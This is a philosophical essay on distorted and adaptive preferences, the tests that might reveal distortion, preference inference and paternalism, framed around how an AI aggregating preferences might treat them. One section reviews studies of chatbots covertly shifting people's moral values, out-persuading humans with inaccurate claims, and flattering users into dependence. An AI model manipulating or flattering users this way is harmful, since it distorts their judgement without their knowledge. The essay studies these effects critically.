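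Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. Someone who grew up far from the sea may love hill-walking and have no interest in sailing. Her options explain this preference, but it would be silly to discount it. For Bruckner, an adaptive preference is worth pursuing if its holder endorses it on reflection. He admits that it is hard to say how much reflection this takes. People can endorse contradictory preferences after a moment's thought, and if we require them to know everything, we face Sobel's and Rosati's objections to fully informed advisers.

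### Whether endorsement or history makes a preference one's own

Bruckner's test resembles an older idea of Harry Frankfurt's. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict who hates his craving takes the drug against his own will in a way that an addict who is happy to have the craving does not. On this view, a desire is someone's own if he wants to have it and wants it to move him to act. Friedman's example is awkward for this view because the woman's higher-order desire is her wish to be obedient, which her upbringing gave her.

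Suppose Agnes, who is 68, has pneumonia and refuses antibiotics that would almost certainly cure her. She grew up in a farming community whose elders taught that old people should make way for the young. She has thought about this for years, believes it, and is glad that she does. Her case tests how far a person's endorsement can settle whether a preference is distorted.

Her refusal is her own by both Frankfurt's test and Bruckner's. Other philosophers have suspected that these tests are too easy to pass, because an upbringing can produce both a preference and the endorsement of it. They also ask how the preference was formed.

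According to John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Agnes's view is her own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she noticed the process. The process must also not have damaged her ability to reflect, and she must not be deceiving herself. So the answer depends on her childhood. She meets these conditions if the elders answered her questions and let her meet people who lived differently. If they beat children who asked questions, her lack of resistance shows very little about whether the view is her own.

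Alfred Mele's test, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is whether a person came to hold a value through a process that bypassed her ability to control her own mind. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she cares about philosophy above everything else. Beth, another philosopher, has other interests until her dean hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. The two women now want and endorse the same things, but Beth's devotion to work is not her own because the brainwashers bypassed her control over her mind. The test is hard to apply to a child. Beth already had values and a developed judgement to bypass, whereas the elders formed Agnes's judgement at the same time as her view. If forming the two together disqualified a value, nobody would own the values they learned in early childhood.

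Agnes also passes Colburn's test, since she knows she got her view from the elders and holds it anyway. Even Khader's definition may not cover her, if living in better conditions would never change her mind.

Suppose that the same elders taught Agnes's sister to look after the sick, and that she became a nurse and endorses this value as fully as Agnes endorses hers. The two women's histories are the same in every respect that the tests consider, so anyone who calls Agnes's view distorted and her sister's genuine must be relying on what the views are about. They may be right that Agnes's view is a bad one, but they should defend this as an objection to its content, not as evidence that the tests are too weak.

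We can consistently say that the elders wronged Agnes and that her refusal is now her own. Her wish about her own treatment is self-regarding, but her belief that her neighbours should make way too is an external preference, like Walter's. We can respect her refusal without giving her any say over their antibiotics.

### Influence and distortion

The sister's case leads to the main objection to the idea of distortion, which is that every preference has social and emotional causes. Margaret may want to go home because her mother died badly in a hospital. Henry's love for his daughter is an emotion, and so is the fear of death that keeps most people taking their medicine. If such causes were enough to disqualify a preference, no preferences would be left to aggregate. CEV even includes some social influence on purpose.

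So we need to distinguish between kinds of cause. If Henry's daughter tells him that she would miss him, she gives him something true to consider, whereas the nephew's lie keeps the truth from him. Grief for his wife may remind Henry of what he valued in his life, but panic at four in the morning may leave him unable to think about anything except the next hour. These cases suggest that, roughly, an influence distorts a preference if the preference depends on the person not knowing, or being unable to consider, something he himself would treat as relevant.

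This account covers false beliefs, panic, successful lies and the case of the fox. It doesn't treat Margaret's memory of her mother as a distortion, as long as she can also take in that hospitals have changed. It relies on a claim about what the person would treat as relevant, so it has some of the same difficulties as idealised preferences, though Henry's case takes little idealisation because he needs only a few facts and a decent night's sleep.

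The standard handles some social pressure badly. Suppose Henry's relatives really do despise him for staying alive, and he knows it. His wish to die may then be an accurate response to his situation, much as a man with a gun to his head prefers to hand over his wallet. Somebody has wrongly taken away the option each man would have chosen, which in Henry's case is to live among people who treat him decently. A designer who records only "Henry prefers to die" leaves out the preference that matters most here, which is what he would want if his relatives stopped despising him.

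### Whose values people find in the true self

In ordinary life, people question a wish by saying it "isn't really him", and seldom ask about covert influence. *Practical Ethics*, an Oxford blog, discusses a man called Pierpont whose church taught him to disapprove of his own attraction to men. According to the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the public tends to see the attraction as part of Pierpont's real self, while most philosophers would say his real self lies in the values he endorses.

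Experiments suggest that people's judgments about someone's true self depend on their own moral values. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed and asked participants how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Participants were more likely to see the true self in changes they thought morally good than in changes they thought bad. In another study, liberals saw more of the true self than conservatives did when someone moved towards liberal values, and conservatives saw more of it when someone moved towards conservative values.

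In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found both patterns again. After setting aside other factors in the analysis, the moral direction of the change accounted for about 39% of the variation in one measure of true-self judgements in the original and 20% in the replication. The effect of politics rose from 4% to 35%. The replication gives better estimates of both effects because its sample was much larger. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas and colleagues report that the belief in a morally good true self appears across several cultures and even among misanthropes.

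These findings are a reason to be suspicious when an observer's view of what a person really wants matches the observer's own values. Someone who admires self-sacrifice may think the real Agnes is the one who refuses the antibiotics, while someone who thinks every life is precious may be equally sure that the real Agnes wants them. Yudkowsky's Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to stop hating, may seem more typical than he is for the same reason. The findings do not show that people have no true selves, or that judgements about them are always wrong.

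Judgements of this kind also affect medical decisions. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans aged 51 or younger about a patient with an illness that is curable but fatal if untreated. The patient had stated a preference about treatment while well, but stated the opposite preference after developing Alzheimer's disease. The patient was the participant's own future self, a close friend or a stranger.

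| The patient with dementia now | Would follow the present wish: stranger | Would follow the present wish: oneself | Patient is still the "true self": stranger | Patient is still the "true self": oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants treatment, having refused it earlier | 78% | 59% | 75% | 51% |
| Refuses treatment, having wanted it earlier | 64% | 54% | 59% | 53% |

Most participants followed the patient's present wish, although the usual view in law and medical ethics favours the wish she stated when she could still understand the decision. They were more willing to follow the present wish for other people than for themselves, and they answered similarly for friends and strangers. When the patient now wanted treatment, participants who thought her true self was still there were more likely to provide it. When she now refused treatment, the same link appeared only for strangers.

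The answers are harder to interpret because the patient who wanted treatment was generally happy and the one who refused it was generally depressed, so some participants may have responded to the mood rather than the wish. Mood can't explain why participants answered differently about themselves and about others, because the moods were the same in both cases. Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own reasons well enough to see that their later self has lost them, but know too little about anyone else to notice such a loss. If so, observers may underestimate how much Margaret's present refusal would matter to her if she later developed dementia and cheerfully asked for the operation.

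### AI systems as an influence on preferences

An AI that aggregates people's preferences may also have helped shape them, because millions of people already discuss their decisions with chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far such conversations can change people's minds. In four studies with 6,923 people, participants had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. Three of the studies measured participants' agreement with British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

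Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. This advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems could deliver, since it disappeared when the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length at human speed.

By the rough standard above, presenting people with many facts needn't distort their preferences, because it gives them more to consider. But the number of factual claims, accurate or not, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Some of them therefore presumably left with new false beliefs and felt they had learned something.

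Most of the effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. They had not preregistered this follow-up. An AI that measured people's views on the evening after such a conversation would get a different result from one that measured them the next year, though people who talk to a chatbot every day may never have the months-long break during which the effect faded.

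A chatbot shifted people's moral judgments in one study, although moral values may be harder to change than opinions about policy. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. When the first chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

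The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale unless they were already there. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the shift. But the comparison scenarios started near the middle on average, so their stability is weak evidence against it. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they did not notice the manipulation, but the evidence is indirect. The study is a reason to take covert influence on moral views seriously, but it is too small to show how strong that influence is.

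An AI can also influence people without arguing for anything false. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an assistant that suggested opinionated text, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Writers might therefore endorse every sentence of an essay that differs from the one they would have written alone. The study's design could not establish that the assistant changed anyone's opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which flattering advice about a personal conflict made people less willing to repair it. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and participants trusted it more than the franker one.

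*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million everyday conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude itself classified the conversations. It looked for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example when the chatbot confirmed a delusion or when a user handed moral decisions over to it. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. But moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where someone like Henry might ask whether he is a burden.

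A conversation that could distort a person's judgement may not do so, since he can ask for a moral opinion and then make up his own mind. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and found no case of a distorted value judgement. They could detect one only if the user expressed regret or something like it in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone whose values shifted without his noticing. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of distorted beliefs received a larger share of favourable ratings than average. Ratings were much worse where users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with regret.

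## Ways to tell a distorted preference from a settled one

Suppose a nurse hears Henry say that he wants to die because he is a burden to his daughter. She can't tell directly whether the wish comes from a false belief, his relatives' influence or a bad night, but she can change one of these and see whether his answer changes. Any such test can wrongly clear a distorted wish or cast doubt on a settled one. Paul's wish for his rival's death, by comparison, may be as settled as a wish can be.

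### Supplying information

The nurse can test Henry's wish to die by telling him what he may not know and then asking again. If he wants to live after learning that his daughter would much rather have him than her free evenings, his wish to die depended on a mistake. Paul may be mistaken too. If he hates his rival for reporting him to the tax office, and a letter shows that somebody else did it, his hatred may go away. If he already has the facts right, this test won't reveal any distortion.

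The nurse can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about, such as one that rests on a lie the nephew told in private. She may also overlook failures of attention. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. Telling them about British traffic would not help. Henry may likewise know that his daughter loves him but be unable to keep it in mind when he is in pain.

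Information can also sway a settled wish without correcting a mistaken belief. Margaret might agree to the operation after an hour of cheerful recovery stories, even though she already knew the odds. One safeguard is to have someone who favours the opposite choice select and present the facts on another day. If she agrees with whoever spoke last, she is responding to how the facts were selected.

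### Asking again on another day

The nurse can check whether Henry's wish comes from a passing mood by asking him the same question at noon, at night and a week later. Passing states can affect even choices about the future. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Among workers whose snack would arrive at the same time of day, those who chose in the late afternoon more often picked something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, even though their hunger that afternoon didn't predict how hungry they would be a week later.

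As Infante and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle whether the apple or the Mars bar was the better choice. If Henry says at night that he wants to die and at noon that he wants to live, mood clearly affects his answer, but somebody still has to decide which mood is the better guide. The nurse might go by the answer he gives most often. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with counting. The first is that the total depends on how the nurse divides up the occasions, since asking every hour of the night will produce more night-time answers. The second is that the best condition for judging may be rare. If a specialist gets Henry's pain under control only on Sundays, and Henry wants to live only on Sundays, then asking him once a day will produce six answers out of seven in favour of death.

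Asking again won't reveal a distortion whose cause is constant, such as relatives who complain every day or a depression that lasts for months. A settled wish can also waver, as Margaret's might if she panicked on the night before going home. And Agnes, who refuses antibiotics for her pneumonia, may die before anyone can ask her again. Paul has hated his rival for twenty years and passes this test easily. If a promotion made him forget the man for an afternoon, nobody would conclude that the hatred wasn't his.

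### Asking in private

If Henry's relatives leave the room and he then says he would like to live, he was probably falsifying his preference in front of them. Survey researchers can go further with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the researcher. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, used one in a national survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35. Saudi husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. When asked directly but anonymously, 82% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home.

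Other men saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. For a random part of this group, the list also included the position about women's work. If the average count is 2.0 without it and 2.8 with it, about 80% of the men support it, though nobody can tell which ones. The actual estimate was also 80%, so the men who answered directly do not seem to have been hiding much.

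An AI could use a list experiment to estimate how many dependent old people claim to want to die but don't, but the result wouldn't show whether Henry is one of them. To find that out, somebody has to talk to him alone, and he may fear that his relatives will hear about it. He may also have come to agree with them, in which case he will say the same thing in private. A private interview can even add pressure if the nurse plainly hopes that he will choose to live.

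Paul may express more hatred in private. He may say in company that he wishes his rival well, and admit only to someone he trusts that he wants him dead. In that case his public statement is distorted, and correcting it replaces a friendly preference with a murderous one.

### Correcting beliefs about other people's views

A man may think women should be allowed to work and still keep his wife at home because he believes other men disapprove. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group had agreed, even though they had an incentive to guess correctly.

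The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, each man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who weren't told the number, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who were. Sign-ups rose from 21% to about 33% among men who had guessed too low and did not change among the rest.

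Three to five months later, the researchers called the men. About 16% of those who had heard the true number said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. For job interviews, the figures were 6% and 1%. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives were working.

These were men's choices about their wives' work. In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, compared with 33% when the company first told them that 82% of the men in the national survey supported women working outside the home.

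Bursztyn and colleagues think the correction mostly revealed what the men had wanted all along, since the great majority already supported women's work. But they did not ask for the men's opinions again afterwards, so they can't rule out that the correction changed some opponents' minds. Among the 65 men who had opposed women's work, sign-ups rose by an estimated 11 percentage points, though in so small a group this could be chance. Those men may have changed their minds, or they may have kept their opinion and given in to the majority. In the latter case, the correction would have caused preference falsification instead of reducing it.

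A correction on one question may not carry over to another. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women working. It found markedly different patterns when it asked how women working affects the family.

Henry may believe that his whole family thinks he has lived too long, when only his nephew does. In Saudi Arabia, people who rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives misjudged others' views most. Few families discuss whether a grandfather is a burden, so Henry could make a similar mistake. If learning the truth changes his mind, his wish rested partly on misjudging his family. But if they really do want him gone, his wish will pass this test even though their contempt produced it.

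Paul might fall silent out of shame if he learns that his neighbours like his rival, or grow bolder if he learns that they secretly hate the man too. In both cases what he says will change, but his hatred may not.

### Telling the person where the preference came from

Some preferences disappear once the person holding them learns what explains them, as with the fox and his sour grapes. The nurse can test Henry's indifference to the garden by telling him that it seems to have begun during the year when nobody could take him there. If he then asks to go, his indifference was probably a way of coping with being unable to go.

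Arbital considers a similar test for someone with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A sufficiently clever helper could work out what she would ask for after learning about circular preferences. But her answer might vary wildly depending on how someone explained them, in which case Arbital suggests a simpler method, such as letting her choose from all three at once.

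Explanations do influence real people in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a puzzle about gambles, in which people disagree about the rational choice. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants reversed their earlier view of what was rational. A good argument for the other answer might have moved people the other way.

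A false explanation can also be convincing. A therapist who tells Margaret that she refuses the operation out of grief for her mother may make her doubt a refusal that she based on the survival figures. People can reject a true explanation because they have blind spots about their own biases. Henry may agree that guilt clouds other people's judgement but deny that it clouds his. Paul may accept that his hatred began when his rival humiliated him at a dinner twenty years ago, and think this an excellent reason for it.

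### Asking for the value behind a position

Henry's wish to die presumably reflects something he cares about. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot built on GPT-4 to look for such values. They asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan like "abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then drafted a "values card" listing what the person pays attention to in such choices, which they could edit until they were satisfied. The process produced a card for 97% of participants.

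GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from living by one value to living by another. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser, meaning roughly that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along the arrows. If some people find A wiser than B, and others find D wiser than A, D gains support from both judgements. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair.

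An interview of this kind might help Henry a lot. If the chatbot asked what he pays attention to when he thinks about his daughter, he might say that he looks for ways to leave her free to live her own life. A paid carer on weekdays would serve that value, whereas his death might leave her grieving for years. But the chatbot asks the questions and drafts the card, so he could also be adopting a value that the chatbot suggested. The stories are even more leading, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to the model's biases. And if most participants thought it wiser to let one's family decide how much care to give than to spare them trouble, the graph would record other people's view of how Henry's values should develop.

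Paul's case shows a different problem. A value belongs on a card only if the person honours it or finds it good in itself. Paul might offer fairness, and say that he notices when people prosper by cheating. The killing would not appear on his card. Fairness may be what he really cares about, or he may have picked a respectable value because he had to name one. If he simply wants the man dead, he can't put that on the card. The format then excludes a hostile preference without anyone having to argue that such preferences shouldn't count. The researchers claim some robustness against well-meaning people who repeat slogans, but not against malicious ones.

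*Full-Stack Alignment (2025)* builds on this work by proposing "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about, as a common language for AI systems and institutions. The values are supposed to stay intact as they pass from one level to another. If an interview had turned Paul's hatred into a concern for fairness, every later level would receive only that concern.

### When the answers conflict

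By now the nurse may have collected answers that contradict one another. Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking x above y, written xP\*y, only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold for every choice judged reliable in which both were available, regardless of the other options, the time of day, the wording or who else was present. Under weak assumptions the ranking contains no cycles, and it never overrules a choice judged reliable.

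This rule is demanding. In one example, a man takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. He has chosen both taking the jam and taking nothing over the other, so the rule ranks neither higher. The rule can rank more options if someone first excludes choices made under bad conditions.

Suppose Henry depends on heart tablets, and staff have asked him four times whether he wants to continue them. He said no at 4 a.m. and when his relatives were in the room. He said yes when he was alone with a doctor and after his daughter visited.

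| Answers struck out | Reason given | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither above the other |
| At night | Panic | Neither above the other |
| At night; with relatives | Panic and pressure | Continuing above stopping |
| With the doctor; after his daughter's visit | Persuasion and guilt | Stopping above continuing |

Henry's four answers are the same in every row, so the ranking depends entirely on whoever decides which of them to believe.

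Bernheim and Rangel want objective reasons for disregarding a choice. They would disregard one when the person misunderstands his options because his attention, memory, foresight or learning has failed. In their example, a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have a reason to disregard the second choice, because he may not have been able to read the written part. They define a mistake as a choice made in an unreliable situation that contradicts the person's choices in reliable ones.

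These reasons apply to the answer Henry gave while he believed the nephew's lie, and perhaps to the one he gave at four in the morning. They don't clearly apply to the one he gave in front of his relatives, because he may have understood his options well. Paul has made no mistake, and he wants his rival dead whatever the time and whoever is with him. Unless someone excludes all his choices, the rule ranks the rival's death above the rival's survival.

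### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues doubt that removing a person's errors would uncover a consistent preference underneath. They call the attempt "preference purification", in which an economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without errors in her reasoning. In one experiment they describe, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first figure is too low or the second too high.

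Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has perfect information and superb intelligence, memory and self-control. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows more about cake, but his extra abilities don't determine how much he should want it, so the cake's position may influence him as much as it influences Joe. They argue that purification assumes a rational agent with fixed preferences is trapped inside Joe's psychology, and that nobody has explained how this agent thinks.

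They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for exactly the same electricity, since we can safely assume that the customer would rather pay less. Henry's false belief about his daughter is also an uncontroversial mistake. But if he knows everything relevant and still wants to die at night and live during the day, there may be no fact about which preference is his real one.

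The objection matters for medical decisions. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and knows her preferences only from her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor would estimate how far the patient exaggerates losses and misjudges probabilities, correct her answers for both, and act on the result. This correction, like the conversion Yudkowsky proposed for George-Plus, could discard something the person really cares about.

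*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be described as ones that fit together, without supposing that an inner agent already holds them. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but it doesn't settle which valuation to count, since $3.12 in both conditions would be just as consistent as $7.12. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that approaches differ mainly in how they infer the preferences that should count. Some assume that these preferences stay the same in every context, and others rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices decide. Someone who insisted that preferences stay the same would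 look for a single preference behind what Henry prefers at night and what he prefers during the day, and might have to invent one.

### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough to resolve these difficulties, so a powerful AI could not avoid them just by observing everything Henry does. If Henry takes his heart tablets every morning, for example, at least three explanations fit his behaviour.

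| Henry's way of choosing | Value of taking the tablets | Value of stopping | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks what he values most | 1 | −1 | Takes them |
| Picks what he values least | −1 | 1 | Takes them |
| Takes them whatever he values | 0 | 0 | Takes them |

In general, let R be a reward function, which gives the value a person places on each action in each situation. Let p be his planner, which turns those values into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all his biases as well as his good sense. Now define an opposite planner, −p, that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative: (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we give this planner the opposite rewards, the two minus signs cancel:

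(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So a man who wants R and pursues it fairly sensibly behaves exactly like a man who wants the opposite and is equally consistent in acting against what he wants. Watching him in more situations doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in all of them. What Henry tells the nurse is also behaviour, so her tests can show that his answer changes under certain conditions, but they can't by themselves show which answer expresses what he wants.

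Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation in the last row is probably simpler than either, because it only has to list what Henry does. A realistic account also has to specify how strongly panic, guilt and habit affect him.

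An AI that settled on −R would be extremely dangerous in practice, because it would work to bring about whatever Henry wants least. The two researchers also propose that an AI is manipulating a person when it pushes him into situations where he chooses badly by his own standards. But one can apply this test only if one already knows what he wants.

### Assumptions about human minds

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an AI would need some too.

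A common assumption is that people usually choose what they value more, and that their mistakes are random. In a standard version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Henry takes his tablets on nine mornings out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so taking them is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than stopping. This rules out the possibility that Henry usually chooses what he values less. But the assumption fails when the mistakes aren't random. Suppose the AI sees Henry only when his relatives are visiting, and he refuses the tablets on eight of ten such days. It will infer that stopping is worth ln 4, or about 1.4, more to him than taking them, when he may only be afraid of looking selfish.

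Later researchers therefore made more specific assumptions. In 2015, Owain Evans and his colleagues wrote programs that infer what a person wants while looking for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the near future. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a later paper, then under review, in which a program first assumes that a person is nearly rational and then learns that person's systematic errors.

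Another approach is to assume the person has a particular desire and use it to infer his beliefs. As Infante and colleagues explain, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin assume that people prefer more money to less. They infer from someone's bets what he believes, and if his beliefs are wrong, they work out what he would have chosen with correct ones. An AI could do the same with Henry. If it assumes that he wants his daughter to be happy, his wish to die suggests that he believes she would be happier without him, and she can say whether that is true.

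Any of these assumptions could be wrong about a particular person, and people don't entirely agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People even judge their own values differently when the order of a survey's questions changes.

If the AI assumes that people mostly pursue what they want, it will conclude that Paul, who has spent twenty years looking for ways to harm his rival, really wants him dead. A designer could instead have the AI assume that nobody truly wants another person's death, so that it classifies Paul's hatred as an error in his planning. But the designer would then have excluded the wish because of its content and described the exclusion as a discovery about Paul's mind.

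## When correcting a preference is paternalism

Suppose the nurse concludes from her tests that Henry wants to die partly because he is wrong about his daughter. She can tell him the truth and leave the decision to him, which hardly anyone would call paternalism. It is harder to know what she may do if he hears the truth and still wants to die. A further problem with an AI is that it might decide it doesn't need to ask him.

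### Leaving out, correcting and stopping

An AI that distrusts a preference can leave it out of the aggregate, act on a corrected version of it, or stop the person from carrying it out. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wanted to exclude external preferences) calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. Whether any of these responses meets this definition depends on the reason for it and on whose life is at stake.

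An AI that leaves out Paul's wish for his rival's death is not being paternalistic, because it does so for the rival's sake, and the rival's survival was never Paul's to decide. Police officers who take away Paul's gun are not being paternalistic either, even though they use force. They would be if they took it only to spare him the guilt, and so would an AI that quietly weakened his hatred because he would sleep better without it.

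Henry's wish is about his own life, so the reason for leaving it out matters more. An AI that discards what he said in front of his relatives because it doubts he meant it is trying to measure his preference accurately. But if it accepts that he meant it and discards it because he would be better off alive, that is paternalism, even if nobody uses force on him. If the AI is very powerful, Henry may have nobody else to turn to, so it may make little difference to him whether the AI ignores his wish or forbids it.

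When Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond, and the AI gives him box B, the AI acts on a corrected preference. If there is no time to ask him, this is a favour. If there is time, the AI can tell him where the diamond is and he will correct himself. The correction becomes paternalism if Fred understands the explanation and still asks for box A, but the AI gives him box B for his own good.

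### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Others may argue or plead with him for his own good, but they may not compel him. One of Mill's reasons was that the public will probably interfere wrongly, because a person usually cares more about his own life than anyone else does and knows far more about it. Mill also thought that people develop judgement only by using it, and that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not the best in itself.

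Mill allowed an exception for a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and he does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would warn someone about to cross and then let them, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated to think.

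In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes with a dangerous choice only when the choice is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides an informed, voluntary choice for the chooser's good. Feinberg also held that a choice must be more fully voluntary the more dangerous it is and the harder its effects are to undo. For example, a tired man's decision to buy a sofa may be voluntary enough to respect, while a request to die made in the same state is not.

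If Henry wrongly believes that his daughter wants him gone, he is like the man on the bridge, and somebody may hold him back long enough to tell him the truth. Margaret has read the survival figures and knows what she is refusing, so soft paternalism gives a surgeon no reason to operate on her. But people may stretch the word "involuntary" too far. A doctor who treats every wish to die as proof of a disordered mind will never count one as voluntary, so he can overrule every patient who wants to die and still believe that he is only protecting them from accidents.

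### Consent in advance, and coercion without it

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. When the crew tighten the ropes as the Sirens sing, they are carrying out his own decision. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin suggested that rational people would agree to some interference on this basis, as insurance against their own ignorance or weakness. They would want it especially for decisions that are irreversible or made under great pressure. He put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to use the least restrictive method that works.

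A short waiting period before an assisted death looks like insurance that many people would take out, including many who want the option of dying. But unlike Odysseus, who ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast, most people haven't asked in advance to be restrained. Saying they would have agreed if they were rational relies again on idealised preferences, with all their problems.

Sarah Conly, another American philosopher, argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that some coercion is justified without consent. In her view, people persistently misjudge risks and give too much weight to the near future, and warnings often fail to correct this, so Mill was too confident that each person knows best how to get what he wants. Conly would ban cigarettes, because most smokers want a long and healthy life more than they want to smoke. She would support a ban only if the choice conflicts with the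 person's own long-term aims, the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would achieve the same result more efficiently.

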